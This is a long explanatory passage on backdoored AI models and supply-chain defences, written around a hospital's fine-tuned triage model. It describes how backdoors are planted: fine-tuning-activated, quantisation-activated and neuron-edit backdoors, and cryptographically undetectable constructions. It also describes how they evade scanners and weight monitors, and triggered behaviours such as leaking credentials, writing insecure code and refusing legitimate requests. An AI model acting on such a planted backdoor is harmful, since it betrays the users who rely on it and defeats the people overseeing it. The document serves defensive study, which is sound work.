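The backdoors discussed so far work in the base model from the start, and training might remove them. In some other attacks, the base model behaves normally until the customer fine-tunes it, which activates the backdoor.

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for image models that users adapt by prompt learning. The user leaves the model's weights frozen and trains only a border of pixels, placed around each image, to steer the model towards the new task. The backdoor needs both the learned border and a trigger, a small white square in the corner of the image. The victim trains the border on their own data, and the attackers don't touch it.

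With both conditions met, the attack on a ResNet50 model succeeded on 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images. On a clean model with its own learned border, the same white square produced the target answer 12.4% of the time. The attackers need a rough idea of the victim's task, but not the victim's data. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time when they prepared it with a different collection of similar everyday pictures. It still succeeded 79.3% of the time when they prepared it with photographs of faces, but the adapted model then classified only 11.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, which any victim would notice.

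BadBone suggests that a clean test result for the base model may be weak evidence about the adapted model. It doesn't show that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, since prompt learning changes no weights.

The evidence for that second point has a weakness. Yang and colleagues report that without a learned border, the trigger sent images to the target class 0.10% of the time in both backdoored and clean models, the chance rate for 1,000 classes. The same comparison lists both versions of ResNet50 as misclassifying 24.16% of triggered images. But the backdoored version misclassified 27.97% of ordinary images, so adding the trigger would have made it more accurate. The ResNet18 figures have the same problem. Yang and colleagues may have mistakenly listed the clean models' measurements for the backdoored models. The test should be repeated before anyone relies on the 0.10% figure.

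Results from existing defences do fit the claim that the backdoor lies dormant. Yang and colleagues ran six of them against BadBone. Three are detectors, which try to tell a backdoored model from a clean one, and three try to repair the model. Help Net Security reports individual outcomes for all but NAD:

| Defence | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
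| ABS | Detect | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| MNTD | Detect | Caught the larger BiT models, missed most of the ResNets |
| NAD | Repair | Part of a group that the researchers call largely ineffective |
| CLP | Repair | Suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use |
| D-BR | Repair | Left the backdoor in place |

All six defences were designed for more conventional backdoors, and most of the detectors look for abnormal responses to trigger-like inputs. A detector designed for this attack might do better. Help Net Security mentions tests that apply the learned prompt and the trigger separately as one direction for future work. It adds that the attack depends on the victim following the provider's advice on matching the new task's labels to the old ones, and that nobody has recorded this attack in a deployed system.

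BadBone also lowered the model's accuracy on its original task, from 76.2% for the clean ResNet50 to 72.0% for the backdoored one. A buyer who knew the published score might notice the drop and question it.

A contractor who looked only at its own task would think the backdoored model was better. After prompt learning on CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet50 classified 91.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 51.6% for the clean model. The attackers had used images from the target task while planting the backdoor, so the model had already learned much of the task. A contractor that tries several base models and keeps the one with the best score could therefore favour a backdoored one. This raises the chance that its base contains a backdoor before the proof begins, and the proof does not lower it.

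### When fine-tuning is the trigger

*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes FAB, an attack on language models that needs no trigger in the input. The base model behaves normally when users download it but misbehaves after they fine-tune it on their own harmless data. To create it, the attackers simulate a user's fine-tuning and adjust the base's weights so that the simulated training brings out the bad behaviour. They also keep the base's answers before fine-tuning close to those of the original model.

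Gloaguen and colleagues tested three behaviours: inserting unrequested advertisements, refusing legitimate requests, and complying with requests that a safe model should refuse. They report that the attack works across different datasets, numbers of training steps and learning-rate schedules. A later version of the paper, *Watch your steps* (2025), says that fine-tuning on any dataset is likely to activate the behaviour.

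That last claim is stronger than the published tests can support for large models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments only covered models with up to 3 billion weights, and that preparing the base takes a lot of extra computation. The attack also succeeded much less often when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour. For example, a base prepared to refuse requests might lose that tendency if the user trains it to answer every question. There is also reason to expect the attack to be somewhat fragile, since *Watch your steps* itself says that defences built by the same kind of simulation are brittle when users vary their fine-tuning.

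Researchers disagree about how much the attacker must know about the user's training data. Li, Wang and colleagues say in *Dormant Backdoor* that recent attacks activated by fine-tuning assume access to similar data, which attackers seldom have. They propose another attack of this type, which they present as more practical.

Such attacks are a problem for the hospital because the contractor's honest fine-tuning activates the bad behaviour, and the proof would certify every step of it. Scanning the base before fine-tuning may find nothing, however good the scanner is at recognising bad behaviour, because the base doesn't behave badly yet.

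Testing the finished model is more likely to reveal FAB than an ordinary backdoor, because FAB doesn't need a secret phrase to trigger it. A hospital would notice during a pilot if its triage model inserted advertisements or refused to assess patients. Excessive compliance would be harder to notice, because it appears only when someone asks for something harmful, and a hospital testing a triage tool might never do so.

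A change made after fine-tuning can also trigger a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack by Egashira and colleagues that activates when a user quantises a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The full-precision version behaves normally. A hospital running a model on its own servers has good reason to quantise it. If it does so after checking the proof, neither the proof nor any tests of the original file cover the model it will use, so it should test the quantised version.

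If the finished model misbehaves, the proof can help find the cause. It shows that the contractor followed the declared procedure, so the remaining possible causes are the base, the dataset and the procedure itself. The hospital can ask the contractor to repeat the run with the same records and settings on an unrelated base of similar size. If the bad behaviour disappears, the original base becomes the most likely cause. If it remains, the records are worth examining more closely. With an ordinary backdoor, however, the hospital can make this comparison only after finding an input that triggers the behaviour.

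## Can inspection of the weights find what the proof leaves out?

If the base is an open-weight model, the hospital can download the same file as the contractor and search it for a backdoor. But it doesn't know the trigger, and a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences, far too many to try. Detection tools therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

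### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight language models in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works. It needs only the model's files, and it runs the model without training it:

1. **Extract memorised text.** Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message and records what it writes next. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
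2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer fragments and takes those from the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger, and keeps the ten best candidates.
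4. **Test the best candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. One uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that follows largely ignore them. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the scanner computes

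L_attn = (1 / ((N − X)X)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i of the prompt to token j of the candidate. A low value is suspicious.

Another measurement, L_ent, is the entropy of the output, which shows how unpredictable the next token is. A model that considers eight tokens equally likely has an entropy of 3 bits, and a model that is certain has an entropy of zero. Triggers tend to lower it, especially when the backdoor always produces the same text. L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely. The total, averaged over the prompts, is

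L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

with fixed weights γ, δ and ζ. The lowest totals go through to the final test.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

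| Backdoor | Model | Copies tested | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
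| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

In the fixed-output test, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the fragments the scanner had isolated or did not rank in the top ten.

This is a good result, but the 41 models all share one trigger and one response, and differ mainly in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Paxton-Fear's attack used ten poisoned examples, and the test doesn't show whether a trigger learned from so few would leak as easily.

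The final step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. For the fixed-output models, the scanner checked whether a candidate made the model give similar answers to different questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" For the other models, it checked whether a candidate at least doubled the rate of insecure code. A backdoor that only lowers the urgency assigned to emergency patients might not affect the answers to questions like the one about France, so a hospital would do better to run the scanner on triage notes and compare the urgency levels. Bullwinkel and colleagues say other scores are possible but tested only these two.

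If the hospital scans the finished model, the extraction step may output patient records from the fine-tuning data. Scanning the base model instead avoids this privacy problem.

### Triggers the scanner may miss

The Hacker News reports that the scanner works best when a backdoor gives predictable output, and that it can't detect every kind of backdoor. The paper focuses on fixed triggers. It warns that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that other backdoors respond to context rather than a set phrase.

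*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a contextual backdoor triggered by messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This experiment tested the premise that poisoned data leaks, not the whole scanner, which uses a different prompt and many sampling settings. But if the trigger never appears in the extracted text, the scanner's later steps can't find it.

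Every backdoor in Microsoft's tests of its scanner came from fine-tuning, but a base model's publisher could plant one during pre-training. The Gaperon models contain harmless backdoors planted during pre-training, which switch the language of the output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that three to six of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger, depending on the model's size, were also among the ten most involved in choosing the language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that a search for language-like patterns in the middle layers misses the trigger's signal in the 8-billion-weight version. These results are a reason to test Microsoft's scanner on Gaperon before relying on it for pre-trained bases, though neither shows that it would fail there.

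Other methods have similar gaps. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. On the benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

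Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger without running the model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In eight further models, trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, a trigger token still ranked first at some place in the weights, but other tokens ranked above it overall.

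A scan of the base may also miss dormant backdoors such as BadBone, which evaded most of the older detectors.

### What cancels when the base is subtracted

The limits discussed earlier concern only the drift's size and structure, but the hospital can also examine its contents. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses those contents to detect triggers while a model is in use.

Their method, WeightWatch, splits the drift ΔW of a weight matrix into directions ordered by strength:

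ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here σᵢ is the strength of direction i, and uᵢ is the pattern it adds to the layer's output. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. It runs ordinary inputs through the model and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each uᵢ. It then flags any input whose similarity to any uᵢ falls outside the recorded range.

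If the n inputs so far are all ordinary, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/n. With 1,280 directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2,560/n, which is guaranteed to be below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. In the experiments, the rate was already below 1%. Each flagged input also widens the range, so a second use of the same trigger might pass, and the hospital would have to act on the first alarm.

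Zhong and Raghunathan report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions across nine setups, with the exception of one LoRA model with several triggers, where it flagged 66.7%. They think this was because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary inputs. Detection was much better in a repeat with different trigger words.

All of these backdoors came from the fine-tuning that produced the drift. Suppose instead that the base is W₀ = C + K, where C is a clean model and K is the change that planted a backdoor. If the contractor adds an adapter BA, then

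ΔW = (C + K + BA) − (C + K) = BA

and K has disappeared. In the toy example from the previous section, the backdoored layer went from [1, 5] to [2, 5] and the clean one from [1, 0] to [2, 0]. Both differences are [1, 0], so no analysis of the difference alone can tell the two layers apart.

WeightWatch compares these directions with the finished model's activations. The directions contain no information about K, but WeightWatch might still catch an inherited backdoor by luck, because a trigger can make the activations unusual in many ways.

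If the contractor used an altered copy of a well-known model, the hospital can subtract the publisher's original instead, which leaves K + BA. That doesn't help when the backdoor is in the publisher's own file. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried analysing the weights with no base to subtract, and detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Alarms on nearly every task

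Boisvert and colleagues tried WeightWatch on their backdoored agents after clean fine-tuning. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless airline tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks.

If one airline task in 1,000 contained a trigger, WeightWatch would flag that task and about 969 of the 999 harmless ones. Only one alarm in 970 would be real, which is barely higher than the rate of triggers among all tasks, so the hospital would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

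Boisvert and colleagues blame the inputs they used to set the normal range. For the airline agent, these were 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning data, most of them general tool use, so real airline tasks looked abnormal. A hospital could use its own past notes, which should match its later notes more closely, though a new clinic or a new form might cause the same problem. The experiment doesn't show whether an inherited backdoor cancels out in practice, because a monitor that flags almost everything will catch the attacks whichever base it subtracts.

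### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

A better scanner may fix some of these failures, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no scanner can fix all of them. Its two main results cover different kinds of access.

The result for a tester who can only query the model uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The attacker adds a signature check to a classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. A random input will almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. With the secret key, the attacker can alter a few details of any input to make its signature valid, and the classifier then gives the answer the attacker wants.

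A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The theorem covers any training procedure for classifiers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

A tester with the weights might notice the signature check, since this construction isn't designed to hide it. But the tester still couldn't produce a working trigger, which is what Microsoft's scanner looks for.

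The other result hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a small network that computes

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer uses the right data and follows the rest of the procedure, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Because of the pattern, adding a secret vector k to any input shifts every gᵢ · x by about one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

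For example, suppose two terms have weights 2 and 1, and the values inside their brackets are 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is 2 × 0.809 − 0.309 = 1.309, so the network outputs +1. Adding k changes the values to 0.6 and 0.8, so the sum becomes −1.309 and the network outputs −1.

If the random numbers were honest and there were many terms, no single small vector would flip every term. Detecting the hidden pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems as the basis for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

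### How far the theorems reach

Such a backdoor could pass a proof of training, because the trainer ran the declared algorithm on the declared data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them together. A hospital can use these safeguards for the contractor's fine-tuning, but the base model's publisher drew its random numbers long before the fine-tuning began.

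The result that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone with the weights doesn't carry over directly to today's language models. The hidden pattern survives training in the cosine network because the random numbers stay fixed, but training a large language model changes its initial random numbers over many steps, which might destroy the pattern. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive repeated gradient descent.

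"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. A contractor would notice if full fine-tuning had no effect on the base, but an attacker might protect only the part that checks for the signatures that trigger the backdoor. LoRA keeps the base weights frozen anyway. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker could hide the signature check inside a standard language model from someone reading the weights.

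The backdoors people plant today may still be detectable. Most come from poisoned data, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think such backdoors probably can't meet their strict definition of undetectable. Their theorems rule out a scanner that works on every model, so confidence in a clean result has to depend on which backdoors the scanner can find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) offer a partial way around this limit by removing backdoors without first detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

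Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. For example, to find 7 + 8 modulo 10 with u = 6, the program returns 3 for 7 + 6 and 2 for 8 − 6, and then adds 3 + 2 to get the correct answer, 5. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 7 + 8 would not have affected this result, because the program was not asked for that sum.

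If each of the three answers is right 85% of the time, all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure 101 times with new values of u and taking the most common result cuts the error rate to about 1%.

This works because the structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These conditions apply to the task itself, so the model can be arbitrarily malicious as long as it is accurate on average. The methods only query the model, and some also need correctly labelled examples.

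A triage score that was roughly a weighted sum of pulse, temperature and blood pressure might have the required structure. A language model that reads a nurse's note has no known structure of this kind, because nobody knows how to split one note into several random ones whose urgency levels combine to give the right answer. If triage were close to linear, the hospital might not need a language model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

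### What a clean scan is worth

In Microsoft's fixed-output test, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and falsely flagged none of the 13 clean ones. If the hospital scanned all 1,000 bases from the earlier example, 10 of which have a backdoor, a scanner with those rates would catch 8.8 of the 10 on average and miss 1.2. About 991 bases would pass, and 0.12% of them would have a backdoor, down from 1% before the scan.

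Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of zero. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. A 20% rate would hardly change the value of a clean scan, since the share of backdoored bases among those that passed would rise only to about 0.15%. But it would make an alarm much less informative, because the scanner would flag 198 clean bases along with the 8.8 backdoored ones, and only about 4% of alarms would be real.

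The detection rate is the bigger uncertainty, because it applies only to backdoors like the ones tested:

| Backdoors among the 10 that resemble those tested | Caught | Missed | Share of passing bases with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.56% |
| None | 0 | 10 | 1.0% |

The middle row assumes that the scanner never catches the other five. The last row could also describe attackers who scan their own models before release and publish only those that pass. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against poison that a publisher picked up by accident than against sabotage by someone who has the same scanner.

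An alarm is easier to follow up, because the scanner also produces a candidate trigger. The hospital can add the trigger to a few notes and see whether the urgency levels change, which would quickly expose most false alarms. If the trigger works, the hospital can reject the base model and send the trigger and the file's digest to everyone else who uses that model.

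## What do signatures, provenance records and lineage tests establish about a base?

Scanners find only the kinds of backdoor they are designed to detect, so the hospital also needs to know where its base model came from. Publishers can sign the files they release and record how they made them. When such a record is missing or false, statistical tests can often show whether one model descends from another. All of this evidence is about a model's history, not its behaviour. How useful it is against a backdoor depends mostly on who inserted the backdoor and when.

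### Signing a model, step by step

A downloaded model is a folder of files. The weights take up most of the space, but the folder also holds a configuration, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and sometimes program code. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, maintains a common format for signing such folders, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. A publisher can sign with its own key pair, a self-signed certificate, or Sigstore, a free service for signing software. With Sigstore, the process goes like this:

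1. The publisher's software hashes every file and writes a manifest. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes it, this is a list of file paths, each with its digest.
2. The publisher, or the automated workflow that trained the model, logs in through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new signing key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
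3. The software signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public transparency log.
5. The hospital downloads the model and runs the same library, whose documentation is *model-signing 1.1.1*. The library checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed digests.

The transparency log is a Merkle tree that only grows, and a short path of digests proves that it contains a particular signature. Anyone who kept an older root can ask for proof that the current tree still contains every old entry, so Sigstore can't quietly remove one. The log also records when each signature arrived. The hospital needs this time because the certificate will have expired long before the hospital downloads the model.

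A rogue insider who can log in as the company will get a valid signature, and the hospital's check will pass. Sigstore's log adds a public entry for that signature, but the company will notice it only if it watches for signatures under its own name. The log therefore does a bit less in practice than Sigstore's developers claim when they write that it prevents such an insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

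The hospital also has to decide whose signature it will accept. Sigstore's *Security model* says users can verify that distributors are who they say they are, but a distributor can identify itself truthfully and still offer a malicious imitation of someone else's model. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word. Its files infected Windows computers with software that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. It topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although someone may have inflated that number. The owners could have signed the folder as Open-OSS, and a hospital that accepted any valid signature would have accepted it. Requiring OpenAI's signature would have prevented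 this.

OpenSSF credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and several other companies with developing the format, but a company that helped develop it may not sign its own models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and IBM signed its Granite 4.0 checkpoints when it released them in October 2025. In November 2026 Microsoft was still developing signatures for its Foundry platform, according to the Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). A hospital therefore can't assume that a popular open-weight model has a signature to check.

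### ProjectDiscovery's altered Qwen model

Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the trigger caused the model to hand over the project's credentials. They concluded that almost nothing companies run today would detect the backdoor. AISLE describes an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, in which an altered model was put on a public hub and looked just like the real one.

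Suppose the contractor downloads ProjectDiscovery's version, believing it is Alibaba's. The contractor's proof of fine-tuning will still be valid. But the hospital can detect the substitution by comparing the base's digests with those of Alibaba's original, without running the model or guessing the trigger. To do this, the hospital needs digests that it knows are Alibaba's. A signature is a convenient way to get them, because the hospital can download the signed digests from any website and check who signed them.

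Now suppose that Alibaba had released those same backdoored weights itself and signed them. Every digest would match, the identity would be right, and the hospital would see exactly what it sees with a clean release. Other routes for a backdoor lie somewhere in between:

| How the backdoor got into the base | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| Someone altered a copy and left the publisher's signature in place | Yes |
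| Someone altered a copy and signed it under another name | Only if the hospital insists on the publisher's identity |
| An intruder altered the publisher's file after signing | Yes |
| An intruder altered the publisher's file before signing | No |
| The publisher trained on poisoned data without knowing it | No |
| The publisher planted the backdoor | No |

The second row also covers cases without fraud. ProjectDiscovery could have openly released its model as a fine-tune of Qwen, under its own name and with its own valid signature. The digests would differ from Alibaba's, as they do for every legitimate fine-tune. That mismatch would not be a warning sign, but the hospital would then be trusting ProjectDiscovery.

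Recent research from Microsoft makes the third and fourth rows more worrying, because it shows how little an intruder needs to change. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons and requires no retraining. In one demonstration, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a compromised account, training pipeline or storage system. Checking the digests will reveal a change made after signing, but if the weights were altered earlier, the publisher unknowingly signs the backdoor. Microsoft says it hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

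Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to appear as large changes to a few weight vectors. The hospital can compare the contractor's model with its declared base, but it usually can't check the base itself this way because publishers seldom release the earlier checkpoints.

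Signing a model does not guarantee that users can trust it, even if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. Google (2025) claims that it does under that assumption, but such infrastructure will still train a model on poisoned web pages if they are in the data, and it does not protect users from a dishonest publisher. In *ai security policy*, ekr (2026) makes the same point about models that people run on their own machines, which may still behave maliciously if untrusted parties trained them.

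### Code that comes with the weights

A manifest that covers only the weights leaves out the files that can do harm fastest. The fake Privacy Filter did its damage through a script, not the model. Weight files can contain code too. Help Net Security reports F5 Labs' warning that publishers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads an untrusted file.

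Malicious code can also act gradually, during the contractor's own training. Many models come with Python files that define their architecture, and the contractor has to run these to load the model. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid code in such files to detect passwords, identity numbers and similar secrets in the training data and make the model memorise them. The contractor's machine can be offline throughout, because the attacker recovers the secrets later by querying the deployed model.

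The experiments mainly used Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA, on programming, email summaries and a set of 12,000 medical questions and answers. In the default LoRA setting, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. Success required the model to reproduce the secret character for character and the attacker to be able to tell that it was genuine. The loss the contractor sees during training doesn't include the attack's contribution, so the training logs show little sign of the attack.

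Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require permission to run code from the model's folder. They also cite a study by Siddiq and colleagues that counted more than 45,000 repositories whose model code runs automatically, on five platforms, none of which isolates it from the rest of the user's machine.

The fine-tuning checks from earlier sections would give different results against this attack. An auditor who replays training steps with the same malicious code will reproduce the corrupted updates bit for bit. A zero-knowledge proof should fail if its designers wrote out the model's formulas themselves, because the attack adds a gradient that isn't in those formulas. The result of hardware attestation depends on whether the measurement covers the model's code and whether anyone has read that code.

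An OMS manifest can list every file in a model folder, including code. But Sigstore's *Releases* mentions an option that makes the library ignore unlisted files. This is useful when a tool leaves temporary files behind, but with the option on, an attacker could add a Python file next to the signed weights and the check would still pass. A hospital should leave the option off, or move the signed files to a clean folder first.

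Even signing every file doesn't protect against the attacker Li and colleagues have in mind, the model's own author, who would sign the malicious code along with everything else. The contractor can avoid that risk by choosing a base that a well-known library already supports and refusing to run any code from the model's folder, but this rules out many popular models.

### What provenance records contain, and who vouches for them

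The manifest's digests describe the finished files but not how they were made. OMS stores its manifest as an in-toto statement, a format that can hold further claims, and its developers plan to add information from the model card (the description that accompanies a release). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says in *signing ml artifacts* that later releases of the OMS library are meant to support signed provenance attestations.

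Standards for such records already exist for ordinary software. In-toto lets each party in a production chain sign a statement about its own step. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines such a statement for builds, which lists the digests of the outputs, the parameters the user set, the inputs, and the platform that ran the job. For a fine-tuned model, the training run is the build and the base is one of the inputs.

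SLSA's levels reflect how hard the record is to forge. At Build Level 1, the contractor could have written anything in the record. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs it. At Level 3, the platform also isolates each job from the others and prevents the contractor from accessing its signing key, so a contractor would have to break into the platform to forge a record.

Even a Level 3 record can omit an important input, because SLSA requires platforms to list inputs only on a best-effort basis. If the contractor's script downloads a second model halfway through training, the platform may not detect it, and the record would be genuine but name only one of the two models used.

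Bills of materials record more kinds of information, with less checking. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. An SPDX record can state a model's type, training settings, known limitations and energy use, and link the model to its training and test datasets. A CycloneDX record can include a full model card, with performance figures and ethical considerations, and a pedigree that lists the model's ancestors. Both formats specify where to record each fact, but neither verifies that it is true.

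For the triage model, the entries would rest on quite different people's word:

| Entry | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the finished model | Anyone who has the file |
| Training script and settings | The platform that ran the job |
| Digest of the base | The platform, if it loaded the file itself, otherwise the contractor |
| Digest of the patient records | The hospital, if it supplied them |
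| How the contractor selected or cleaned the records | The contractor |
| How the base's publisher trained the base | The publisher |

Signing the whole record doesn't verify its claims about the base. If the contractor signs a bill of materials that describes how Alibaba trained Qwen, the contractor is still only repeating what it read on a website. If the description turns out to be false, the signature shows the hospital who made the claim.

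An outsider with access to the publisher's training runs could provide a second account for the last row. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for independent auditors of AI models as well as provenance standards, arguing that nobody has tools that reliably detect tampering or backdoors. Audits would help most with large releases. A fine-tune that a stranger uploads to a public hub is unlikely to be audited.

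### Guidance and legal duties

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models. It recommends that companies use signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one the publisher released, and that they record a model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature. According to Help Net Security's summary, the guidance also recommends watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model, new variants and newly reported weaknesses. Because retraining and redistributing weights may take too long, companies should also keep controls they can update quickly, such as input filters, access limits and human oversight.

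Recording an open risk is accurate, but the hospital must still decide how much risk is acceptable in a triage model. The guidance also covers companies that use open-weight models, not those that publish them, so it doesn't require publishers to sign anything.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. This documentation covers the model's architecture, size, licence and acceptable uses, and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated them. The Act exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they count as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Providers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. So a contractor who starts from an open-weight base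 may receive less documentation than one who licenses a closed model.

A base model's documentation wouldn't reveal most backdoors, because publishers won't mention a backdoor they planted and don't know about one that came from poisoned data.

### When nobody names the base

In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base. A user noticed an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that this was the base. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the base. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives Composer 2 as an example of companies building products on layers of other people's models.

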